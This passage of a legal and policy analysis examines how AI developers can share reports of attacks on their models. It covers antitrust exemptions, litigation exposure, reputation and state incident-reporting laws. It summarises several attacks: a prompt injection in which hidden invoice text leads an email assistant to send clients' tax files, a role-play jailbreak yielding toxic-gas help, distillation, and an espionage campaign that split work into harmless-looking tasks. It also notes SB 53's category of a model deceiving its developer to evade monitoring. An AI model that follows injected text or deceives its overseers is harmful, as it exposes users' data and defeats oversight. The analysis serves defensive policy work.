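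The model must also "substantially" facilitate the weapon, and an answer that repeats a school textbook may not be enough. A chemist's rating of the answer would be the best evidence. Jailbreaks that produce fraudulent emails or sexual images of real people would generally fall outside the bill, however much harm they cause.

A report of distillation falls under the first risk only if the distiller is a covered nation or an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs. Being based in China is not enough to meet that test, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, are private companies. Congress used broader wording in a 2021 infrastructure law, which also covers companies "subject to the jurisdiction" of a covered nation's government. The sponsors plainly want to reach Chinese AI companies, but a developer that is only moderately confident about who distilled its model will know even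 less about who directed the distiller.

The developer's best reply is that the bill protects efforts to identify and investigate a potential risk. On that reading, the developer could share evidence of a campaign that might serve a covered nation while still trying to find out who ran it.

Distillation by an American rival would be much harder to fit into the exemption, because lost sales are not on the bill's list of risks. Schnabel and Crane, who support the bill in Just Security, point out that a model's safeguards do not reliably carry over to a distilled copy, so a developer could argue that the rival's copy would help people make weapons. A court would probably want evidence about that particular copy.

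The employee's proposal to stop serving the reseller exposes a flaw in the bill's drafting. The bill excludes boycotts, price-fixing and market division from the information-sharing exemption, but not from the exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI. That second exemption covers limits on the "use" of AI. Developers could argue that refusing to serve a reseller limits the use of their models, and that the bill therefore lets them agree to refuse once they have notified the Justice Department.

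A court might reject that argument, since Congress would be unlikely to forbid boycotts in one paragraph and allow them in the next. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the conduct that would stay illegal. It also describes advance notice as required for any coordinated action, although the bill requires notice only for delays and limits. Congress could fix the boycott problem by applying the exclusions to both exemptions.

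### Comparison with the 2015 Act

| | Antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may exchange | Cyber threat indicators, defensive measures and help with a cybersecurity threat | Information and help relating to the six AI security risks |
| Agreements to delay or limit AI | No | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department |
| Purpose | Cybersecurity | Exclusively AI security, and in good faith |
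| Who must prove the purpose | Not stated | The company that claims the exemption |
| Exchanges that stay unprotected | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans | Prices and costs |
| Protection from other lawsuits | Yes, under section 106(b) | No |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

The bill leaves fewer kinds of exchange unprotected, which would help the developer share the 3,000 account identifiers that a plaintiff might call a customer list. It would also let companies discuss release dates, which they would have to do to coordinate a delay.

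The bill would not protect companies from privacy, contract or injury claims. If the developer sent the role-play to a competitor, the Texas subscriber could still sue under the Stored Communications Act, and someone harmed by the gas could still sue both companies. The accounting firm could still enforce its confidentiality clause.

The bill's public-records exemption is equally narrow. It covers the notices that companies send to the Justice Department about coordinated delays, and information derived from those notices, but not an attack report that a developer sends to CISA. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), an announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA's AI Security Center among the bodies through which companies could coordinate. The antitrust exemption might cover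 what companies tell each other there, but anything they gave the officials would need a different exemption from FOIA.

The bill also uses the 2015 Act's definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity". A court would probably still use those definitions if the 2015 Act lapsed, because the bill cites the section that contains them, but copying them into the bill would be safer.

### How the bill developed

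The idea began as a much shorter text from the Law Reform Institute, which Schnabel leads. In a draft dated May 30, 2025, quoted by Felstead, the main provision was a single sentence that exempted exchanges of information or assistance about a "frontier model risk". That sentence did not mention good faith or coordinated delays, but the Institute also proposed letting the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions.

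Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed most of the present structure in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) includes the burden of proof, the internal controls and the notice before a delay. It gave enforcers more power than the later bill does. Companies had to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General, and either one could remove the protection by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive.

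On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks offered a version without the FTC as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The Senate did not vote on the amendment but ordered it to lie on the table, which kept it available for later.

Ten days later, the sponsors introduced the separate bill, which gives more protection to coordinated delays. The June and July amendments exempted exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, while the new bill expressly exempts the agreement itself. It also names distillation in the first risk and, unlike Latta's amendment, leaves the companies' good faith for a court to judge.

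H.R. 9914 went to the House Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026), and S. 5105 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The annual defence bill offered a faster route. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

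Congress had not enacted the exemption by early December. If the bill does not pass, alone or as part of a larger package, before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A company that hopes to rely on the exemption should check the final text of the defence bill, since earlier drafts do not reliably show which provisions will remain.

### Security cooperation or cover for collusion

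Supporters argue that some AI risks require companies to act together and quickly. Schnabel and Crane give the example of government testing. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. A developer willing to allow 90 days might lose customers to a faster rival. If several developers agreed to wait 90 days, they would be agreeing to delay their products, which the bill would allow.

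Schnabel and Crane cite Meserole's testimony that distillation has helped shrink American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6–10 months in 2025 and by 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison shows how much of the change is due to distillation, because trailing developers also improve their own methods.

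The 14 endorsing organizations listed in the sponsors' announcement include trade associations and Health-ISAC, but Google is the only Forum member. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that companies free to coordinate on threats would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument even for people who doubt that antitrust law is the real obstacle, because if Congress passed the bill and companies still did not share, it would be clear that something else was stopping them.

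Critics have mostly attacked the companies' broader request for permission to slow AI development together, without discussing this bill's text. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, reported that two Senate Republicans criticized such exemptions. In ProMarket, Singh warned that Project Glasswing, a consortium through which Anthropic used its Claude Mythos model to find software flaws, could violate antitrust law. Singh called for oversight to keep the consortium from becoming a front for an illegal cartel.

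These concerns apply to the bill too. Competitors that meet to discuss security may learn about each other's products, and the companies best able to judge whether a rival's model is dangerous may also profit if its release is delayed. Some supporters seem to read the bill broadly. Google welcomed the chance to collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks", but the bill covers work on the six listed risks, not AI standards in general.

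Schnabel and Crane think the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, which seems right for information-sharing. A company that used an attack report to discuss prices would get no exemption for that discussion, would bear the burden of proving its purpose, and could still face triple damages.

The safeguards are weaker for coordinated delays. The notice is confidential, and the government may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one, so a customer or start-up that suspected collusion could not get it from the Justice Department. The fifth risk could also justify very broad restrictions, because AI does a growing share of AI research and almost any advanced model might speed up the next one. Companies would still have to show a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes, but they would choose the evidence and could begin the delay before anyone reviewed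 it.

A June article in Lawfare argued that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Both may be true, so Congress has good reason to consider the delay exemption separately. Congress could add a time limit and require a public summary of each notice. Companies would not need that exemption to share any of the three sample reports, and Congress could protect sharing attack data without it.

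### Adding AI terms to the 2015 Act

In March, CNAS urged Congress to update the 2015 Act for AI when it renews the law. This would protect companies more than the Schiff–Banks bill would, because changing the Act's definitions would extend all its protections to AI, including immunity from lawsuits and the override of privacy law.

How much a company gained would depend on which definition Congress changed. The AI wording in the House renewal bill would not settle whether refusal training is a security control or whether ordinary answers to a distiller's questions involve any harm to a system. To cover those cases, Congress would have to add safeguards against dangerous output to the definition of a security control and add large-scale extraction of a model's capabilities to the definition of a cybersecurity threat. It could take the wording on extraction from the Schiff–Banks bill.

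The privacy override is also the main argument against such a broad change. If refusal training became a security control, a developer could send the government the relevant part of a user's conversation about poison despite the Stored Communications Act, even though a novelist might type the same role-play as a would-be poisoner. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring companies to remove the user's identity unless somebody's life was at risk. It could also start with distillation, where the most useful data is account details and traffic patterns, which reveal less about people's private lives.

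Any AI terms in the Act would expire with the rest of it, so this approach depends on a long renewal. Congress could pass both these terms and the Schiff–Banks bill, which would be permanent but protects against fewer kinds of claim.

Companies can already get limited antitrust protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Felstead explains that courts judge joint research under the Act by the rule of reason, and that companies that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses rather than three times those losses. Several developers could use the Act for a joint programme to test their models against jailbreaks. It does not protect agreements to restrict output, though Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses for safety. Schnabel and Crane object that formal contracts are often unsuitable for fast-moving research. This is less of a problem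 for a permanent testing programme than for an urgent warning.

### A safe harbour in the AI-ISAC's rules

Banerjee and Aarne instead recommend that DHS set up the AI-ISAC with a safe harbour for attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, because existing antitrust protections may not cover them. They also want AI developers to be members, and criticize the AI Action Plan for focusing on infrastructure companies that use AI. They may underestimate how much the 2015 Act covers, since poisoned data that creates a way past a security control looks like an ordinary vulnerability. Their concern is better founded for attacks that only make a model give dangerous answers.

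DHS could not create immunity from antitrust suits by writing it into the centre's founding rules, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. DHS could publish guidance that treats data poisoning as a source of cyber threat indicators, but under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means. If the guidance did not persuade the judge, a company that had relied on it would have no immunity.

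The founding rules could still help as a contract. Members could promise to keep reports confidential, avoid discussing prices and release plans, and not sue each other over reports they share in good faith. Those promises would not bind the Texas subscriber, the reseller or a state attorney general. The centre could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before opening.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the President, or an official with delegated power, approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence to federal and state antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of DHS, used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

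DHS might be able to use the same power to set up an AI-ISAC agreement, but it would first need a finding that conditions may directly threaten the national defence. Foreign distillation and attacks on infrastructure would fit that requirement more easily than a subscriber's role-play about toxic gas. The Attorney General would also have to consult the FTC's chair and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Approval could take months, but members could then exchange reports under the agreement without seeking permission for each one.

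## How a shared report can hurt the company that wrote it

No exemption in force or before Congress would stop the accounting firm's clients from using an attack report in a lawsuit over their stolen tax files. The report can show that the developer knew about a weakness, when it found out and how long it took to act.

### What a report can prove

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. Security researchers have written publicly about prompt injection since 2022, so no developer can plausibly deny having heard of it. The report shows, more specifically, that this assistant would send files to an unfamiliar address without asking, and that the developer had a fix nine days after the firm's warning.

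Product-liability claims usually depend more on a product's design than on how careful its maker was. The report's account of the cause helps a plaintiff make such a claim because it explains how a different design would have prevented the theft. Courts have not settled whether software is a "product," but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed after a teenager's suicide.

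Consumer-protection and securities claims often allege that a company told the public something different from what it knew. After Russian hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of misleading investors. A federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the agency pursue a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website, partly because employees had described serious weaknesses in internal messages and presentations. The agency dropped the case in November 2025. An AI developer runs a similar risk if it advertises its assistant as secure while its engineers circulate memos about the assistant's weaknesses.

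CNAS lists shareholder lawsuits among the risks that discouraged companies from sharing before 2015. The Act bars shareholders from suing a company for sharing an indicator, but not from suing it for misleading investors about its security.

### From the request for documents to the jury

Suppose a thief uses one of the 212 tax files to claim a refund in a client's name. The client sues the developer for negligence in federal court, on behalf of herself and the other clients. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the developer would first ask the judge to dismiss the case. Assume the judge refuses.

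A company must preserve relevant documents once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A developer that claims its lawyers commissioned their analysis in anticipation of litigation can hardly deny that it expected one. If it deliberately deleted the report to keep it from the plaintiff, the judge could tell the jury to presume that the contents were unfavourable.

The client's lawyers then ask for every document about the attack, including anything the developer sent to other companies or to the government. In this pretrial stage, called discovery, each side can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged. The relevance test is easy to meet because Rule 401, in the U.S. Code's *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), only requires evidence to make a fact that matters somewhat more or less probable.

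The developer cannot refuse to give the plaintiff the report just because it marked the report TLP:RED or promised other companies to keep it confidential. It can ask for a protective order limiting who may see the report, which judges commonly grant for technical secrets. The plaintiff can also subpoena the competitors that received the report. They may have to turn over their replies too, and a reply such as "we fixed this in March" could hurt the developer more than the report itself, because it suggests that a fix was already available.

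The plaintiff's lawyers can also use the report to find more evidence. It describes the weakness in precise terms, so they ask for earlier messages that use the same terms and find the engineer's memo from two months before the theft. They might have found the memo anyway, but a good report makes the search much easier. They then question the engineer under oath about who read the memo and why nobody acted on it.

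Before trial, the judge decides what the jury may see. The developer might object that the report is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. This objection would probably fail, because the rules of evidence let a plaintiff use the opposing party's own statements against it.

Warnings from outsiders are harder to use against a company. In the First Circuit's *Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic Industry* (1994), a man sued the maker of his artificial leg after it broke and offered reports of other failures. The trial court admitted reports from before his accident to show that the maker had notice of a problem, but excluded later ones. The appeals court agreed that the later reports could not be used to prove the leg was defective, because their information came from patients, who were not part of the maker's business.

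By the same reasoning, the client could use a competitor's earlier attack report to show that the developer had notice, even if she could not use it to prove that the report was accurate.

At trial, the jury hears that an engineer described the weakness, that the theft happened two months later and that the developer had ticked "severe" on CISA's checklist. The developer can use the same report as evidence that it investigated promptly and tried to protect others. Most lawsuits settle before trial, so the report may mainly affect how much the developer agrees to pay.

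### Rule 407 and later fixes

The jury might reason that if the developer could fix the assistant in nine days, it should have done so earlier. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits that argument. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, a plaintiff cannot use the measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning.

The committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) give two reasons for excluding later repairs as evidence of fault. A later repair is not an admission, since "the world gets wiser as it gets older". More importantly, companies might hesitate to make their products safer if every improvement could be used as evidence against them.

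The rule therefore covers the change that makes the assistant ask before it sends files, but not the whole report. According to the legal treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, courts generally do not treat reviews or studies after an accident as remedial measures. The developer could ask the judge to black out the fix, but the jury would probably still see the cause of the theft and the date the developer learned of it.

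There are exceptions. If the developer disputes that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff may use a later fix to show that it was. For example, if the developer's expert testifies that nobody could have prevented this attack without ruining the assistant, the plaintiff can reply with the nine-day fix. According to the committee notes, a defendant can keep the fix out of evidence by conceding feasibility, which the developer should probably do. A plaintiff can also use a fix to contradict a witness, though courts are wary of applying this exception so broadly that it defeats the rule.

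Rule 407 also does not exclude evidence of a fix made before the plaintiff's injury. Suppose the developer tried the fix with its largest customers eight days after the theft, and the same attacker robbed a dental practice two days later. If the practice sued, the attack report would show that the developer knew about the danger and had a remedy but had not yet given it to everyone.

Courts disagree about whether to exclude evidence of a fix made for reasons unrelated to the plaintiff's injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two product-liability cases. In a case about a cooling device for patients recovering from surgery, the Seventh Circuit excluded evidence of a later change to the warning label and considered the maker's motive irrelevant. In a case about hernia mesh, a federal judge in Ohio required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure.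 Before the Ohio judge, a developer would have more trouble excluding evidence that it changed its assistant if it did so because of a competitor's warning rather than the theft.

Sharing also creates a gap in Rule 407's protection. In *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), the Third Circuit held that the rule does not exclude measures taken by someone other than the defendant. So if a competitor fixed its own assistant the day after reading the report, the plaintiff could try to show the jury how much faster that was than the developer's nine days. The developer would answer that the competitor's assistant was simpler, or that the report had given the competitor most of what it needed.

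It is less clear whether Rule 407 covers the act of sharing. The court in *Cameron* treated letters the maker sent to customers after the accident as remedial measures. A warning to the developer's own customers looks similar, but a report to a competitor is hard to call a remedy for a theft through the developer's assistant, because it would not have prevented that theft.

State courts follow their own rules. According to a guide to evidence from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, courts there also exclude the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident, which would protect much more of an attack report. Texas gives less protection on one point, because *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove the defect. If that rule applies to software,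 a developer should be more careful with its letters to Texas customers than with its report to a competitor.

### Does the 2015 Act block discovery?

The Act does not bar a plaintiff from obtaining the developer's own copy of a report. The provisions on information shared with the government, in section 105 as it appears in the U.S. Code, cover public-records requests, privilege and official use. Section 106 bars lawsuits over sharing. Nothing in either section, or in section 108's rules of interpretation, exempts a report from discovery or keeps it out of evidence.

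A developer would have a weak argument that section 105(d)(3) exempts shared indicators from a state's discovery rules. The argument would be that those rules are a "provision of law requiring disclosure", but the section concerns what the public can get under laws such as FOIA, and DHS and DOJ describe it as an exemption from "sunshine" laws. The developer's reading would also, oddly, let a company hide its own records from a victim by emailing them to CISA.

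Congress did expressly bar discovery of compulsory incident reports in a 2022 law. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects voluntary submissions more narrowly. If a company submitted information in good faith and with the required statement, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit. A plaintiff may still use the same facts if she obtains them independently, for instance from the assistant's logs. The developer probably could not use even this protection, because the accounting firm's email assistant is not critical infrastructure.

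Alston Privacy, a law-firm blog, correctly warned during the Act's 2025 lapse that information companies shared with the government could be discoverable. Renewing the Act would not remove that risk for the developer's own copy, though a lawyer who has seen "liability protection" in a summary of the Act could easily assume it would.

### What regulators may do with a shared report

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (2015) listed a fear that companies had before the Act existed, that the government would use information they shared against them in a later regulatory action. When a company shares indicators or defensive measures with the federal government under the Act, section 105(d)(5) bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using them to regulate the "lawful activities" of any non-federal entity, including through enforcement.

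If the developer sends CISA the hidden text from the invoice, the Federal Trade Commission should not be able to build a case on it. But this protection covers only indicators and defensive measures, so it does not cover a sentence admitting that managers had ignored the engineer's memo. It also restricts only the use of what the developer shared and does not make the developer immune from investigation. The Commission can demand the same logs from the developer directly, provided it does not rely on the shared indicator to do so. The developer would struggle to prove that an investigator got the idea from that indicator.

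The word "lawful" also creates a difficulty, because an agency could argue that misleading advertising is not a lawful activity and that the limit therefore does not apply to a case about it. That reading would make the protection nearly worthless, since every enforcement action alleges that a company broke the law. DHS and DOJ read the section more generously. In their guidance, they answer "Generally, no" to the question of whether a regulator can bring an action based on shared indicators. I think their reading is better because Congress expressly mentioned enforcement actions, but their guidance does not bind a court.

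An exception lets an agency with authority specifically over cybersecurity threats use shared indicators to "inform the development or implementation" of regulations on information systems. After several reports of stolen files, such an agency could require AI assistants to ask before they send documents to unfamiliar addresses. A developer that filed one of those reports would then face a new duty partly because of it, although its competitors would too. According to DHS and DOJ, the drafters saw this as a narrow exception that would help regulators understand current threats. But "implementation" is a loose word, and an agency might claim that it covers inspections.

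Federal officials may also use shared indicators to investigate or prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, identity theft and the theft of trade secrets. This mostly helps the developer, because it wants the attacker who sent the invoice to be caught.

### When silence costs more

Most of the facts in the report exist elsewhere, whether or not the developer shares them. The logs record the theft, the accounting firm has its own copy of the warning it sent, and the engineer's memo is on the developer's servers. A lawyer could conclude from the risks of sharing that the developer should write nothing down and tell nobody, but refusing to write a report would remove only a convenient summary of this evidence.

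Concealment can also create new claims. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and did not announce the breach for a year. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022, a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. In a civil case, hiding a danger can support punitive damages or give victims more time to sue.

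Uber's mistake was hiding the breach from regulators and the people affected. A developer that promptly tells its customers and the authorities, but not its competitors, hasn't hidden an attack in that way, and the 2015 Act doesn't require companies to share. The argument against silence is therefore a strong reason to tell victims but a fairly weak reason to tell competitors.

The two decisions are still connected, because a jury would judge a developer harshly if it warned five competitors on Monday and left the dental practice to find out for itself on Thursday. The developer should warn customers who are still at risk before it circulates the report, or at the same time.

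The developer can also reduce its legal risk by writing the report carefully. Engineers should state what happened, with dates and the technical cause, and leave out guesses about blame. "The assistant sent files without confirmation" is as useful to a competitor as "we carelessly let the assistant send files", and much less useful to a plaintiff. The developer should still include awkward facts that recipients need, because a misleading report could harm them and would look terrible in court.

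### Reputation

Bad publicity worries companies as much as lawsuits do, and economists have studied it more. They usually use event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price predicted from movements in the rest of the market. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of the announcement. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell and colleagues, 2003) examined 43 breaches. It found a strong market reaction when outsiders had gained access to confidential data, but no significant reaction to other breaches.

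If that pattern holds, the theft of the tax files would hurt the developer more than a jailbreak that exposed nobody's data. The comparison is rough, because both studies cover the early years of the commercial internet and neither included an incident involving anything like a toxic-gas recipe.

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6 percent for the withheld ones. According to the study, managers withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price more in any case, so the difference does not measure how much a company gains by disclosing.

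Customers seem fairly forgiving of data breaches. For *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Of those who had received a breach notice, 11 percent said they stopped dealing with the company. But people do not always remember or report their behaviour accurately, and leaving a bank takes more effort than cancelling a chatbot subscription.

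Surveys differ on how much concern for reputation keeps companies from reporting attacks. In the 2005 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, fear of negative publicity was the main reason security professionals gave for not reporting intrusions to the police. But *Cybercrime against Businesses, 2005* (Rantala 2008), a Justice Department survey of a much broader sample of businesses, found that about half of those that had not reported an incident thought they had nothing to gain by reporting it. If AI developers think the same way, legal protection alone will not persuade them to share data, and they would need to get something useful in return.

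The best-known AI example is Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of a Chinese espionage campaign that used its model. The operators broke the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified victims. CNAS stresses that Anthropic's own monitoring detected the attack, which is the detail that reflects best on the company.

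After the disclosure, security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone to check the story or defend against the same hackers, and some critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity or to encourage regulation. Weak safeguards drew less criticism. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Five days after the disclosure, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so the report evidently did not deter them, though they must have negotiated most of the deal beforehand.

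This is a single, unusual case. The victims were other organizations, the attackers were foreign spies, and the story was also good publicity for the model's abilities. A developer that announced the theft of its own customers' tax files would get much less benefit from the publicity. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so nobody could do an ordinary event study. No research compares AI companies that disclose attacks with similar ones that do not, or examines whether business customers leave after a published jailbreak. The older studies also measure the effects of public announcements, and a confidential report to five competitors should do less damage unless it leaks.

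### Three schemes that shield the reporter

Other industries have had the same problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington's Dulles Airport and killed all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

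The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database. The FAA's own regulations bar it from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. A pilot who files within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation, even if the FAA learns of it from another source.

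Under the **Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005**, a hospital's analysis of a medical error becomes privileged when the hospital sends it to a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that studies errors from many hospitals. The privilege also covers the hospital's own copy, so an injured patient generally cannot obtain the analysis in discovery or use it in court. The patient can still get the medical records and question the staff.

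In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the patient safety privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general found that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. This suggests hospitals value the arrangement, though it does not show that patients are safer.

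MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started an AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024 with more than a dozen companies. An organization submits a report on an attack or failure, and MITRE shares an anonymised version with a group of trusted members. No statute specifically protects these submissions. The 2015 Act covers an indicator whether it is sent to MITRE or to a competitor, but a plaintiff can still demand the company's copy of the report.

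| Scheme | Does it hide who reported? | Does it limit regulators? | Does it keep the report out of a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Yes | Yes, for FAA enforcement | No specific bar, but NASA keeps no names |
| Patient Safety Act | From most outsiders | Yes, with exceptions | Usually, including the hospital's copy |
| MITRE's AI scheme | From other members | Only if the 2015 Act applies | No |

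The medical model would help the developer most in the client's lawsuit. If Congress copied it, the developer could write a frank analysis for other companies without having to give it to the plaintiff. But the 212 clients would lose evidence about why their files were stolen. The loss would be small if the privilege covered only the analysis, because the logs and the engineer's memo would remain available, and larger if developers learned to put every candid remark into a protected document. Congress could reduce that risk by excluding anything a company would have written anyway, though courts would then have to decide what that was, as they did with Capital One's breach report.

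### Anonymity among a few developers

Removing a company's name from a report does little to hide its identity when the description fits only one company's product. NASA's reporting system can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so a member that receives an anonymous report can narrow the author to the other five. If the report mentions hidden reasoning, a particular file-search tool or a fix that appeared on Tuesday, the recipient's engineers may be able to identify the author within a minute.

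Some attacks are easier to anonymise. The Texas subscriber's role-play works on at least two companies' models, so MITRE could circulate the technique and say that it defeats several leading models. It could leave out the model's answer, whose style might identify the developer, and hold the warning until other reports describe similar attacks. But waiting leaves the other models exposed, and the warning is most valuable in the first few days. The prompt-injection report is harder to anonymise, because the model version and the fix are useful partly because they are specific.

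Businesses that use AI models could do more of the reporting. Thousands of firms have assistants that read email, so a report from one of them would not identify the accounting firm. It might still identify the model's developer, which would get bad publicity without having chosen to share. Developers might respond by discouraging customers from reporting, either through their contracts or informally.

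Even perfect anonymity in MITRE's database would not help the developer much in court. The client's lawyers can ask the developer for everything it sent to MITRE, and the developer has to answer truthfully.

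## Laws that compel reporting, and the protection they give

If someone stole the weights of a developer's most advanced model and people were hurt as a result, California would require the developer to report it within 15 days, even if its lawyers thought reporting was risky. Where such a duty applies, the developer must tell the government and can choose only what to add to the required report and whether to warn anyone else.

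The duty to report also affects those choices. Once the developer has reported an attack, the government already knows about it, so warning competitors reveals somewhat less. But the developer has to report when it knows least about what happened, and a plaintiff will look for contradictions between that report and later ones. If a developer warns competitors about a reportable attack but forgets to tell the state, the warning is also time-stamped evidence that it broke the law.

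A mandatory report may be of little use to other developers. California requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not require the prompt, so a developer can comply without giving anyone the means to test another model.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies the reporting duty to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

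1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

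A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form.

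Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and did nothing with them, the theft would not be reportable as the first kind.

SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If the Texas subscriber wrote that he would release the gas on Friday, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell anyone, because nobody has yet been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer.

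Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office or the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the office will produce an annual summary without companies' names. The exemption does not bind federal agencies, so if California forwarded a report to one, the developer would need a federal exemption to keep that copy secret.

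SB 53 does not stop a plaintiff from obtaining a report or using it in court. It also states that its duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

The narrow definitions have already caused complaints. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. OpenAI had asked California in August to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight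 (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers should check the definitions again next year.

### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is the reporting deadline. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives it as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. In both states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

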